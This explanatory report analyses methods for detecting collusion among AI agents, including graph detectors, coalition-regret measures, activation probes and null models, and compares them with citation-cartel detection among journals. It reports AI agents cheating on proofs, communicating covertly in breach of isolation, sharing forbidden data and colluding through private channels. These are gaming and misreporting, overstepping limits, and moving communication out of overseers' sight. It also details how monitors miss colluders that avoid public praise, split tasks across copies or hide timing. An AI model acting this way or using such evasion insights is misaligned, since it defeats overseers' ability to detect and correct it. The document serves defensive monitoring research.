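This kind of spread would be hard to detect by comparing the agents' work. In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated had picked up the idea from a teammate but wrote its own code, so software that searches for copied passages would have found nothing.

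Other agents exposed the cheating in DeepMind's group. They read the suspicious proofs in the library, recognised the trick and warned the rest on the forum and in private messages. Twenty-four agents refused to cheat and protested. Several sent reports to a feedback channel that they believed led to the organisers, but the researchers read them only after the run.

A test that looked for agents with links to the cheats would not reliably separate them from the protesters. The protesters studied the false proofs, and at least one tried the trick privately to confirm that it worked. If a monitor flagged every agent that discussed or examined the trick, it might flag all 24 protesters along with the 14 cheats, in which case only 37% of the flagged agents would have cheated.

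### Forbidden and permitted links

DeepMind's agents were allowed to exchange messages, but OpenAI's agents in both incidents were not, which changes how much an investigator can conclude from a single exchange. If agents are supposed to be isolated, the expected number of messages between them is zero, so one confirmed exchange proves, without a null model, that the isolation has failed.

CIDRE would work poorly in such a case. It requires at least 50 citations per group, so it would miss the first messages because there were too few of them. It would also work poorly once the board had grown, because every message on it was unauthorised and a null model fitted to those messages would make collusion the baseline, as with the largest group of reviewers on BSC.

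An investigator still has to confirm that a forbidden link is real. OpenAI found that some agents in training wrote notes for themselves in shared storage, and other agents later discovered them. Such a note becomes a link only when another agent reads it. On a public wiki, the investigator must also establish that the writer is one of the isolated agents and not a person or somebody else's program. Matching answers don't prove a forbidden link, since they can arise without contact.

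The link may also be hard to find. OpenAI's agents were allowed to use the package service, so a connection log would have shown each of them doing something permitted. The messages were in a part of the service that held about 20 million entries, with roughly 1.2 million belonging to the board. Someone had to read the entries to see that agents were using them to communicate.

The number of forbidden links also doesn't show how serious they are. OpenAI later examined one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, so a monitor that only counted messages would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share.

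When agents are allowed to talk, a message between them doesn't prove collusion. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and a busy coordinator is normal in such a team. An investigator therefore needs a null model of honest teamwork on the same kind of task. Earlier runs could supply one if the agents behaved honestly, but an investigator can't safely assume they did. DeepMind's agents cheated in several independent runs, so a null model based on those runs would have included the cheating in its baseline.

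Many groups of agents will have both allowed and forbidden links. If a developer lets agents talk within teams of five but forbids contact between teams, a single message from one team to another is worth investigating. For messages within a team, investigators need to compare them with those of other teams that had the same task, and read them to find out whether the members are sharing work or stolen answers.

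## How well do detectors built for groups of AI agents work in experiments?

Researchers have built detectors that try to tell collusion from ordinary teamwork by using the pattern of messages, how much the agents' actions hurt the rest of the team, and the models' internal states. Some of the reported scores are close to perfect, but nearly all the high scores come from experiments in which researchers secretly told some agents to collude. These scores fall sharply when the honest agents in the comparison have received the same instruction.

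### Who supports whom

The detector most like a citation test is GroupGuard, which looks for agents that back each other and attack everyone else. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested it in *GroupGuard* on teams of five agents, which discussed questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming for up to three rounds. Two agents in each team had secret instructions to mislead the team using one of three tactics. In "false consensus", they endorse each other until everyone seems to agree on a wrong answer. In "targeted suppression", they discredit one member, and in "group exclusion", they reject whatever outsiders propose.

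Each agent is a node. A language model reads every message and labels it as support, a challenge or neutral information, and the labelled messages become weighted links between agents. GroupGuard then searches the support links for tightly connected clusters. For false consensus, a cluster with *n* members and *m* outsiders gets the score

$$\text{suspicion} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{support among members}}{n(n-1)} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{challenges from members to outsiders}}{n \times m}$$

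Suppose agents A and B each endorse the other three times and challenge agent C three times. If every message has a weight of 1, the first fraction is 6/2 = 3, the second is 6/6 = 1, and the suspicion score is 2. The score for group exclusion replaces the second fraction with the share of outsiders that the cluster has challenged, which is one in three here.

The formula has no null model, so it doesn't account for the score honest agents would get. If A and B are honest agents who have both found the right answer and point out C's arithmetic mistake, they also score 2. Searches for dense groups of journals had the same weakness.

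To detect targeted suppression, GroupGuard looks for a victim instead of a cluster. It identifies an agent as a victim only if the agent receives unusually many challenges, its share of support drops sharply, and the challenges come from few sources. Two of these conditions don't work as intended in a team of five.

"Unusually many" means more than two standard deviations above the average. But if the standard deviation is calculated across five agents, no agent can exceed that limit, even if it receives every challenge. Tao and colleagues also tried limits of three and four standard deviations, and accuracy stayed at 84% to 85%. Either their program differs from the published rule or another part of the system made the detections.

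The condition on sources requires an entropy below 0.6, where entropy measures how evenly the challenges are spread among the attackers. Entropy is 0 when one agent makes all the challenges and at least 0.69 when two agents share them equally. A lone critic would therefore meet the condition, while a pair that split the challenges evenly would escape detection. The condition is better suited to finding a single hostile agent than to finding collusion.

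Agents that look suspicious in the graph then answer multiple-choice questions. In one, a colleague has found a missing check in the agent's code, and the agent chooses a response from options that range from thanking the colleague to organising supporters against the criticism. Tao and colleagues selected questions that best separated malicious from benign agents in simulations where they knew which agents were malicious. The questions test one agent at a time, so they can reveal a hostile attitude but not a link between two agents.

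### How accurate is GroupGuard?

Averaged over five sets of questions, GroupGuard's detection accuracy was between 71% and 88%, depending on the tactic and the model. Much of this accuracy came from the test questions. For false consensus with DeepSeek-V3.1, accuracy was 63.4% using the graph alone and 83.2% after adding the test questions. If accuracy is measured per agent, a detector that never flagged anyone would score 60%, because three of the five agents were honest.

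GroupGuard's precision ranged from 71% to 90% and its recall from 75% to 98%. With two attackers among five agents, these figures imply that it flagged roughly 7% to 20% of the honest agents. Tao and colleagues report no results for teams without attackers, so the rate of false alarms in ordinary teamwork is unknown.

The attackers were also easier to find because agents using false consensus were instructed to endorse their accomplices' statements immediately and to marginalise dissent, which is almost exactly what the suspicion score measures. Colluders who avoided praising each other in public would be harder to detect.

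Evidence on larger teams is hard to interpret because two measures that are supposed to be different have identical values. The reported accuracies of teams of 20 agents protected by GroupGuard are 83.2%, 85.4% and 88.0%, the same as GroupGuard's detection accuracies in teams of five with DeepSeek-V3.1.

It is also unclear whether GroupGuard detects coordination. Tao and colleagues tested teams with two attackers who worked independently, and these attackers usually did less damage than coordinated ones. With DeepSeek-V3.1, independent attackers who injected false facts misled the team on 32% of questions, compared with 46% for coordinated attackers who created a false consensus. But the researchers report GroupGuard's accuracy only for coordinated attackers. If it flagged independent attackers just as often, it would be detecting harmful agents in general rather than coordination.

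Other graph detectors leave the same question open. G-Safeguard trains a graph neural network on labelled conversations to find anomalous agents, and its average accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of GroupGuard's in every comparison. SentinelAgent represents agents' interactions as a graph of the steps they execute; Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) mention it among earlier work in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. According to Tao and colleagues, most defences for groups of agents focus on individual malicious agents.

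This limitation is serious if colluders divide a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes an experiment in which Makins and colleagues split an attack across several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. Investigators of the agent ratings on BSC would likewise have to combine the right accounts first.

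### What collusion costs the team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that measures how collusion affects the result of agents' work, so it can find harm that their messages don't reveal. In the experiments, teams of agents divided up software tasks, scheduled patients and supplies in hospitals, and arranged meetings, discussing the work before making their choices. Each task has an explicit formula for the team's score and for each agent's contribution, so the researchers can calculate what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

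"Regret" is the amount by which a result falls short of the best available one. For the whole team, it is the best possible score minus the actual score. For a single agent *i*, it is

$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x_i, x_{-i})$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's contribution to the score, $x_i$ is its actual choice, $x_i'$ is any choice it could have made, and $x_{-i}$ is what everyone else chose. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. If two members each fall 1 point short of their best choice and the other four agents each fall 4 points short, the advantage is 3.

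Nakamura and colleagues produced collusion in two ways. In the "prompted" version, they told two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and should maximise its combined reward. In the "unprompted" version, they only gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, with no hint that they should misuse it. They compared the two versions on 19 models. GPT-5.4 read the conversations and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5, and its ratings matched those of human raters about as closely as the human raters' matched each other.

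| Compared with teams that had no private channel | Private channel only | Told to form a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| **Models whose coalition advantage rose** | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| **Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1** | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The private channel may have had no effect on the agents' actions. Across all the models, the average advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show some increase by chance, and 11 or more of 19 would do so about a third of the time. The first column therefore doesn't establish that agents with a private channel often collude in their actions while their messages look clean, which Nakamura and colleagues call hidden collusion.

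The average collusion rating rose reliably, by 0.51 points. This is modest evidence of collusion, because the simplest of the three rating scales defines a score of 2 as mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one private conversation quoted in the paper, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work. The private channel also gave the two agents more room to communicate, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that extra room from the effect of secrecy.

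GPT-4.1-mini provides the strongest evidence of hidden collusion. In 50 paired runs, the private channel raised its coalition's advantage by 2.18 but raised the collusion rating by only 0.13. However, the confidence interval for the increase in advantage runs from 0.07 to 4.30, and the researchers chose this model for the larger test because its first result had been high.

### Agreeing to collude without acting

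In the opposite case, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper", a coalition plans to collude but doesn't carry out the plan or gains nothing from it. Pairs of agents running Kimi-K2-Instruct tried to collude over the software tasks and got no clear benefit. The researchers suspected that other agents had taken the good tasks first, but letting the colluders choose first made little difference. Better choices had been available, but the colluders hadn't taken them.

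Some colluders got in each other's way when the researchers told them to claim authority over the others or to trade favours. Both members of a coalition sometimes went for the same task, which in the worst case raised the coalition's regret to 2.8 times its level without these tactics. A monitor that read the messages would have correctly identified these agents' intentions, but would have been wrong to assume that they succeeded.

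The total score can hide successful collusion too. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without harming the overall result. When a coalition included the agent that distributes supplies, the team's regret stayed at the level seen in honest teams, while the coalition usually did better than the other agents.

Colosseum would be hard to use as an alarm. Nakamura and colleagues report no false positive rate, and an investigator must already know who belongs to the coalition to apply the measure. A team of six contains 15 possible pairs, and even in an honest team one pair will usually do better than the others. An investigator who searched for the pair with the largest advantage would again need a null model, to estimate how large that advantage tends to be when nobody colludes.

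The measure also requires a formula for calculating what the score would have been under different choices. This is easy for journals, because anyone with the data can subtract a donor's citations and recalculate the impact factor. But there is often no comparable formula for agents that write software or do research.

### Reading the agents' internal states

A monitor may also be able to detect collusion that appears in neither the public messages nor the result. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the model's words.

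Rose and colleagues built the benchmark NARCBench to test probes on groups of agents. Its main part has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. In half of the 100 runs, the researchers told two agents to steer the vote toward the worse option and let them talk privately before the vote. In the other half, all four agents were honest.

The probe learns the direction in which colluders' activations differ from those of honest agents. It then scores each agent by how far its activations lie in that direction. The researchers tried several ways of combining the four scores. The simplest, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score and therefore looks for one odd agent. Deception Split looks for a pair:

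$$S = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - \frac{s_3 + s_4}{2}$$

where $s_1$ is the highest score and $s_4$ the lowest. This formula assumes that exactly two of the four are colluding. It also uses no links between agents. It puts two agents in the same group because both look like colluders internally, whereas CIDRE groups journals by the citations that pass between them.

Rose and colleagues report results mainly as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen guilty case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On new committee scenarios, all four models they tested reached 1.00.

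The probes also worked on blackjack, which was not used in their training. One agent counted the cards and signalled the count to a partner through ordinary-looking table talk. For every model, the best method scored at least 0.99. Claude Sonnet, given the same conversations and some examples, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding pairs.

Performance was much worse on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best method caught 38% of the colluding groups. This figure is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, and a detector with no false alarms in 36 runs could still have an actual false positive rate of up to 8%.

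### Collusion or the instruction to collude?

In NARCBench, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction alone. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it.

The experiment covered 2,500 committee discussions with three to eight agents each, nearly all on one model, Qwen3-14B. Some agents, the "decliners", received the colluders' instruction and private invitation word for word, plus a note that they had decided not to go along. Other agents received an innocent reason to coordinate in private. A probe trained by the NARCBench method separated colluders from decliners no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.46.

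A second published detector, AcMAS, failed in the same way. It measures how far an agent's internal state is from the average state of normal agents, so it looks for individuals that are unusual in any respect. Its code isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step and got these results:

| Agents | Instruction received | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Colluders** | To collude | 88% |
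| **Decliners** | To collude, with a note that they had refused | 85% |
| **Honest coordinators** | To coordinate for an innocent reason | 76% |
| **Ordinary agents** | None | 19% |

AcMAS mostly detected that an agent had received a special instruction. It also flagged nearly a fifth of agents that had received none. Decliners matter to this comparison because they are innocent but share the colluders' most obvious feature. Journals in the same field matter to CIDRE for the same reason.

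Mohsin and Rahman trained a better probe by including decliners and other innocent agents in its training examples. It detected 86% of attempts at a false positive rate of 1% and separated colluders from decliners perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00). But the model could also see the decliners' note, so the probe could have learned to look for an instruction without a refusal. When the researchers had the model process the same public replies again without the instruction, the note or the private messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61. On other models and a code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

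Removing text gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain part of the drop. Another comparison avoids this problem by using runs in which agents told to collude made no private agreement and didn't vote for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% when the colluders acted. When it ran during the discussion, it usually flagged the run in the round when the instruction arrived.

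### Can a probe detect the decision itself?

To separate the decision to collude from the instruction, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same invitation to collude and told them the choice was theirs. By a loose definition of joining, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to tell these sets apart can't rely on the instruction, because every agent received it. On new scenarios, with a stricter definition of joining, the probe's AUROC was 0.98, so the activations contain information about the decision.

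This probe would still make a poor alarm. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 19% of attempts. Adding more kinds of innocent agents to its training data raised this to 45%, but adding more examples of agents that joined didn't help. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed to something in private, which would also be the most common case when monitoring permitted teamwork.

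The researchers also gave some agents a collusive goal through training, without mentioning collusion in their instructions. The probe trained on instructed agents almost always ranked these agents above non-collusive ones, with an AUROC above 0.99. But at the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, it flagged 21% of runs with agents trained on honest replies and 28% of runs with unmodified agents. The probe trained on decisions raised no false alarms in this test, but it detected only 14% of the runs with collusive agents. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probes may have responded to some other effect of the training.

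A probe that recognises instructions could still be useful when an outsider hides an instruction in an agent's input. The operator may be unable to see the instruction, and the probe may reveal that something is wrong, though this would not prove that the agent obeyed.

### Votes and silence

Mohsin and Rahman found two other reasons why probes look better than they are. One is that NARCBench scores its committee runs after the vote. By then, a rule that flags any committee with a vote for the target option has an AUROC of 0.99 in their data. Before the vote, the rule detects nothing because there are no votes to check, so a detector of this kind would report collusion only after it had succeeded.

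The other reason concerns comparisons with monitors that read messages. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote. These attempts mostly failed, but a monitor should still detect them. The researchers built a classifier that was given the option each agent supported in every round, and it caught only 5% of all attempts at a false positive rate of 1%. They treat this as an upper limit on what can be detected from the public record, but the limit can't be strict, because a language model that read the same public discussions caught 25%, presumably from tone or other cues. Still, a graph of public support and challenges would contain little evidence in many of these cases.

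### Planted and natural labels

A planted label shows which agents were instructed to collude, while Clarivate's label shows an unusual pattern of citations, whether or not anyone arranged it. Neither label reliably identifies who colluded. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiment, every colluder voted for the target in only 412 of the 1,000 instructed attempts. An automatic check found no sign that agents had acted on the instruction in 15% of the instructed groups. It also found that agents in 24% of the groups that declined seemed to support the target anyway.

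With either kind of label, a detector can score well by using a shortcut. A probe can simply recognise the instruction that defines guilt in the experiments, and a citation test can match Clarivate's decisions to suppress journals because it measures the same dependence on one donor that leads to those decisions.

| Detector | Who counts as guilty | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GroupGuard** | Agents told to mislead the team | 71% to 88% accuracy | About 7% to 20% of honest agents in attacked teams; not reported for honest teams |
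| **Colosseum** | Agents given a private channel or told to form a coalition | More collusive talk with a channel alone, but no reliable gain | Not reported |
| **NARCBench probes, unfamiliar tasks** | Groups with agents told to collude | 38% recall | 1%, from 36 honest runs |
| **Probe trained with decliners** | Groups told to collude, except decliners | 86% recall | 1% of 1,900 innocent runs |
| **Probe trained on decisions** | The same groups | 45% recall | 1% of the same runs |
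| **Recipient-only citation test** | Journals that Clarivate listed for stacking | 36% recall | Unknown; the test flagged 3.4% of all journals |

The recall figures can't be compared directly because the cases differ so much in difficulty. Planted collusion has a clear advantage for testing, since researchers can produce as much of it as their budget allows, along with thousands of innocent runs for measuring false alarms. By comparison, the citation test had only 28 listed journals to find.

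The disadvantage of planted colluders is that they do only what their designers thought of. The agents on the German wiki, by contrast, used words that Murtuza hadn't at first thought to search for. Rose and colleagues tried their probes in a setting closer to natural collusion, where pairs of agents had to approve or reject each other's work. A fault kept the agents from sending each other enough text to check the work properly, but some approved it anyway without being told to.

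Three of the five methods did no better than guessing on this task, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Only two of the 229 rounds labelled as collusion contained explicit reasoning about colluding. The labels are doubtful because Rose and colleagues can't tell whether the agents colluded or judged the work badly.

Mohsin and Rahman's probe trained with decliners also scored 0.50 on another team's recordings of collusion that nobody had ordered. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89 on the same recordings, because the agents had discussed the collusion openly. OpenAI's agents also discussed their collusion openly, on their message board, before the Hugging Face attack. A detector that reads internal states may therefore miss collusion that anyone reading the messages would notice.

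## How many innocent groups would be flagged?

If collusion is rare, most of the groups a test flags may be innocent, even if the test is seldom wrong about any one group. A test with a 1% false positive rate would flag 100 of every 10,000 innocent groups. Journals provide the best evidence of what such false alarms look like, because researchers have examined the papers behind many of the flags.

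### Heavy citation with an ordinary cause

Some journals cite each other far more than their field and size would suggest, for reasons that anyone can look up. In the crystallography group, 94% of the citations from the two donors to the recipient journal went to a single paper, which users of a program called SHELXL had to cite.

An annual bibliography can have an even larger effect. The *Keats-Shelley Journal*'s "Annual Bibliography for 2015" has 42 pages, 40 of them references. It gave seven other literature journals a total of 119 citations, and without them each journal's impact factor would have been at least 57% lower. CIDRE also flagged most of these journals in earlier years, when similar bibliographies appeared. A list of recent work cites recent papers, so CIDRE's condition about the two-year window doesn't prevent this kind of false alarm.

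A group of surgical journals from 2019 is harder to judge. Two of them required authors to cite a guideline for reporting surgical cases, published in the *International Journal of Surgery*. The two journals cited it 483 times that year, and without these citations the *International Journal of Surgery*'s impact factor would have been 20% lower. It is reasonable to ask authors to cite a guideline they follow, but this guideline's author was an editor of both the *International Journal of Surgery* and one of the citing journals, and 79 people sat on both editorial boards. A new version of the guideline also entered the impact factor's two-year window just as the old one left it, so the required citations continued to count.

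Kojaku and colleagues examined 159 groups that CIDRE had flagged but Clarivate had not suppressed. They applied a series of criteria to each group and stopped at the first one that fitted:

| What the researchers found | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **One paper or author gave more than 20% of the citations within the group** | 93 | 58% |
| **One paper or author received more than 20% of them** | 19 | 12% |
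| **At least two of the journals shared an editor** | 26 | 16% |
| **None of these** | 21 | 13% |

These categories describe how the citations arose, not whether anyone did anything wrong. The first row includes the bibliography, but it would also include a cartel that worked through a single review article. Many of the groups that Clarivate suppressed are also in the first row.

The 20% limit is also low, since a paper that supplies 21% of a group's citations leaves the other 79% unexplained. The researchers assigned each group to the first criterion it met, so a group with both a dominant author and shared editors is counted only under the dominant author. Shared editors are probably more common than the table shows.

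The 21 unexplained groups aren't necessarily the most suspicious. In one of them, *Laser Physics* gave *Laser Physics Letters* 1,984 citations in 2011, twice as many as the year before, and no single paper or author accounted for more than 8% of them. This could be stacking or ordinary citation between sister journals.

Citation links between sister journals are common. In *On Good and Bad Intentions behind Anomalous Citation Patterns among Journals*, Chakraborty, Pradhan and colleagues (2018) found 123 pairs of computer science journals that cited each other heavily. They mention several possible ordinary causes, including journals that specialise in reviews and fields with very few journals.

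One pair they considered suspicious, CoRR and *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, has a simple explanation. They were concerned that CoRR often cited the journal while CoRR's own output grew rapidly, and that the same authors published in both. But CoRR, the Computing Research Repository, is where computer scientists post papers, often before a journal publishes them, so the two would naturally share many authors and subjects.

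### What the statistical correction covers

CIDRE's Benjamini–Hochberg correction doesn't prevent these false alarms, because its 1% limit covers only links that are heavy by chance. Among 1,000 significant links, we should expect at most about ten of these, provided the null model describes ordinary variation correctly. The other 990 or so differ from the null model for some reason, but the correction doesn't distinguish a cartel from a bibliography. The heavy citation of the SHELXL paper counts as a correct result because the block model can't account for it. A test could therefore stay within the 1% limit and still flag only innocent groups.

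Testing whole groups instead of links doesn't solve the problem. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) studied 26 covert influence campaigns on social media, using data on accounts known to belong to the campaigns and ordinary accounts for comparison. They built a separate network for each campaign and type of action, such as using the same hashtag, and searched each network for a dense group. They then shuffled the link weights to see whether chance could produce a group as dense.

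According to their theory, the campaigns in 51 networks were too weak for any test to detect under one null model. The search still found a significantly dense group in 47 of those networks. Only 15 of these groups contained clearly more campaign accounts than a random selection would, so most of them were not the campaigns.

### About 1,000 flagged journals

Mohasel Arjomandi's recipient-only test flagged about 1,000 of 29,611 journals (3.4%) at least once in nine years. These included 10 of the 28 listed stacking journals in his evaluation, so the test flagged roughly 100 other journals for each listed one it found.

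Clarivate may have missed many cases, so the other flagged journals are not necessarily false positives. If they were all innocent, the test's precision would be 1% and its false positive rate about 3.4%. Any guilty journals among them would raise the precision.

Mohasel Arjomandi checked a random sample of 196 flags from a stricter version of the test, which required several fits of the block model to agree. Each flag consisted of a recipient and its largest excessive donor. He compared these pairs with 196 unflagged pairs that had similar numbers of citations in the same year, using three kinds of public evidence that he had chosen in advance:

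| Evidence | Flagged pairs | Unflagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both journals have the same publisher** | 19.4% | 6.1% |
| **The donor is on one of Clarivate's lists** | 5.1% | 0% |
| **A tenth of the citing papers supply at least half of the citations** | 5.6% | 0% |
| **At least one indicator** | 28.1% | 6.1% |

He calls the 28.1% a lower bound on the test's precision. That seems too generous, because the most common indicator, a shared publisher, is also one of the most common innocent causes of heavy mutual citation. In the data of Chakraborty and colleagues, 38% of the pairs with the heaviest mutual citation had the same publisher. Only 8.7% of Mohasel Arjomandi's flagged pairs had an indicator but different publishers.

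The comparison is also imperfect because he didn't match the pairs by field. In a related comparison, both journals were in the same block in 28% of flagged pairs but in fewer than 1% of unflagged pairs. Publishers often own several journals in one field, which could explain some of the difference in shared publishers.

A pair with no indicators isn't necessarily innocent, since two editors with different publishers can privately agree to spread the citations over many papers. The check is good evidence that the flagged pairs are unusual, but it doesn't show how many are cartels.

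### Ten colluding groups among 10,000

Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 groups of agents, and ten of them are colluding. A test with 90% recall flags nine of the ten. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 innocent groups. Only nine of the about 109 flagged groups are colluding, so the precision is about 8%.

For a test with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *π*, the general formula is

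$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With 90% recall, the formula gives these results:

| Colluding groups among 10,000 | Precision if the false positive rate is 1% | Precision if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 8% | 47% |
| **100** | 48% | 90% |
| **1,000** | 91% | 99% |

When collusion is rare, lowering the false positive rate improves precision much more than raising recall does. If the test caught all ten colluding groups, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise precision from 8% to 47%.

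It can therefore be worth missing some colluders to avoid false alarms. The probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained with decliners had 86% recall at a false positive rate of 1%. A stricter threshold lowered recall to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.1%. Among the 10,000 invented groups, the stricter threshold would miss one or two more colluding groups but reduce the false alarms from about 100 to ten, raising precision from 8% to 41%. The estimate is rough, because the 0.1% rate is based on only four false alarms in their 3,894 innocent runs.

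A false positive rate also depends on which innocent groups are in the test. In the main evaluation of this probe, 300 of the 1,900 innocent runs contained agents that had refused an instruction to collude. The probe flagged about 5% of these runs, which would account for about 15 of its 19 false alarms. Its rate for the other innocent runs was therefore about 0.25%. A developer whose agents often refuse such instructions could see a rate far above the overall 1%, and one whose agents never receive them could see a much lower rate.

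The false alarm rate can also change with the task. Mohsin and Rahman trained the probe on committee votes and used it on code reviews without adjusting the threshold, then did the reverse. A threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. For 10,000 innocent groups, that would mean 250 or 400 false alarms instead of 100. To reset the threshold, a developer needs runs of the new task that are known to be honest, but no examples of collusion.

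Repeated tests produce more false alarms. Mohasel Arjomandi's 3.4% figure covers nine years of data, so the share of journals flagged in a typical year must be lower. If a monitor checked each group of agents every hour, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, 21% of innocent groups would trigger at least one alarm within a day. In practice the checks wouldn't be independent, because a group with a harmless habit might trigger an alarm every hour while most other groups never did.

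### When a second check helps

A second test can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes have different causes from the first test's. Suppose an investigator applies a second test to the 109 flagged groups, again with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, about eight of the nine colluding groups and one of the 100 innocent groups remain flagged. Precision rises from 8% to 89%.

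Multiplying the two false positive rates gives 0.01%, but this is valid only if innocent groups that fail one test are no more likely than other innocent groups to fail the other. Two tests on the same data rarely meet this condition. For example, a limit on the share of citations from one donor, a search for unusually recent references, and CIDRE could all flag journals that the *Keats-Shelley Journal* cites, because a single bibliography causes all three patterns.

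The table compares several possible second checks, each with 90% recall:

| Second check | Colluding groups left | Innocent groups left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| **Independent, with a 1% false positive rate** | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| **Independent, with a 10% false positive rate** | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| **Same data, and half of the innocent groups fail again** | 8 | 50 | 14% |

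A crude check that uses separate evidence can thus be more useful than a precise one that uses the same evidence. For the crystallography journals, an investigator could read the instructions to authors, which aren't part of the citation network. Estimating how much a second check helps requires knowing how often it clears innocent groups that the first test flagged, since its false positive rate among all innocent groups can be misleading.

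Combining p-values raises the same problem. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) compared accounts by the posts they reshared, the hashtags they used and the web pages they linked to. Multiplying the p-values from these three indicators modestly improved the ranking of suspicious accounts, but they note that the product isn't a calibrated p-value because the indicators aren't independent.

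Two p-values of 0.05 have a product of 0.0025. Even for independent tests, the probability of getting a product that low by chance is higher:

$$0.0025 \times (1 - \ln 0.0025) \approx 0.017$$

If both tests measure the same event, the correct figure is still 0.05. The product can help an investigator decide which accounts to examine first, but it greatly overstates the evidence.

Adding more indicators doesn't guarantee high precision either. When Iannucci and colleagues pooled seven types of action, the groups they found had a median precision of only 4% to 22%, depending on the null model. The known campaigns were usually easy to detect in theory, but the search often returned dense groups of ordinary accounts instead.

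### Innocent causes among agents

Agents can behave alike for many innocent reasons. A null model can allow for each reason only if the records show which agents it affected.

| Innocent cause | Possible result | What a null model would need |
|---|---|---|
| **A shared tool** | Agents give the same wrong answer because a faulty tool supplied it | Which agents used the tool and what it returned |
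| **The same prompt** | Agents make similar plans and take the same steps | Which prompt each agent received |
| **A common source** | Agents quote the same page, perhaps within minutes | How many agents used the page, and when |
| **The same schedule** | Many agents become active at once | When each agent started and was running |
| **Assigned teamwork** | A few agents exchange many messages | Who belonged to each team, and how much honest teams communicate |

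Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes without any of these causes.

A common source is one of the easier causes to include in a null model. Silva and colleagues' null model keeps each account's level of activity and each item's popularity, but randomises which accounts used which items. In one campaign, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, because very active accounts share many popular hashtags by chance.

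The same method could account for agents that read hundreds of pages, or for a page that almost every agent visits, like the welcome page in Murtuza's data. But it doesn't account for shared topics or timing, so agents with the same prompt could still look suspicious if they all used the same obscure source.

Iannucci and colleagues compared four null models for timing. The table lists them from the simplest to the one that treats the most coincidences as innocent. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect.

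| What the null model allows for | Typical score of ordinary pairs (ideally 0) | Networks where the campaign should be easy to detect | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The period when accounts used this type of action** | 0.055 | 84% | 0.36 |
| **Each account's active period** | 0.021 | 81% | 0.40 |
| **Each account's daily and weekly habits** | 0.005 | 54% | 0.24 |
| **When each item was popular** | −0.002 | 36% | 0.18 |

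The null models that allow for more innocent causes fit ordinary accounts better, but they also treat more real coordination as innocent. The simple models may have done well partly because platforms had mainly caught campaigns that made little effort to hide their timing. More careful colluders could be harder to find with any of the four models.

The model based on popularity also has a weakness. It assigns each account's action on an item a random time from all the times when anyone used that item. If only two accounts used it, once each, the randomised times can never be further apart than the real ones, so the p-value is always 1, even if both accounts shared an obscure link within a second of each other. Such items were common because the data contained only a sample of ordinary accounts. Incomplete logs of agents' activity could have the same effect.

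The same trade-off applies to prompts. An investigator can limit the comparison to agents that received the same prompt, but if all of them colluded, their behaviour would look normal.

Assigned teamwork is the hardest cause to include, because a team that sends a normal number of messages may still be sharing stolen answers.

When investigators can't list every innocent cause, they can use a comparison group. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Interaction Patterns* to re-examine a claim that covert campaigns run by thirteen states had coordinated with one another on Twitter. They added ordinary users who had discussed the same topics during the same period, then tested whether accounts from different states' campaigns interacted more, or behaved more alike, than the corresponding ordinary users did.

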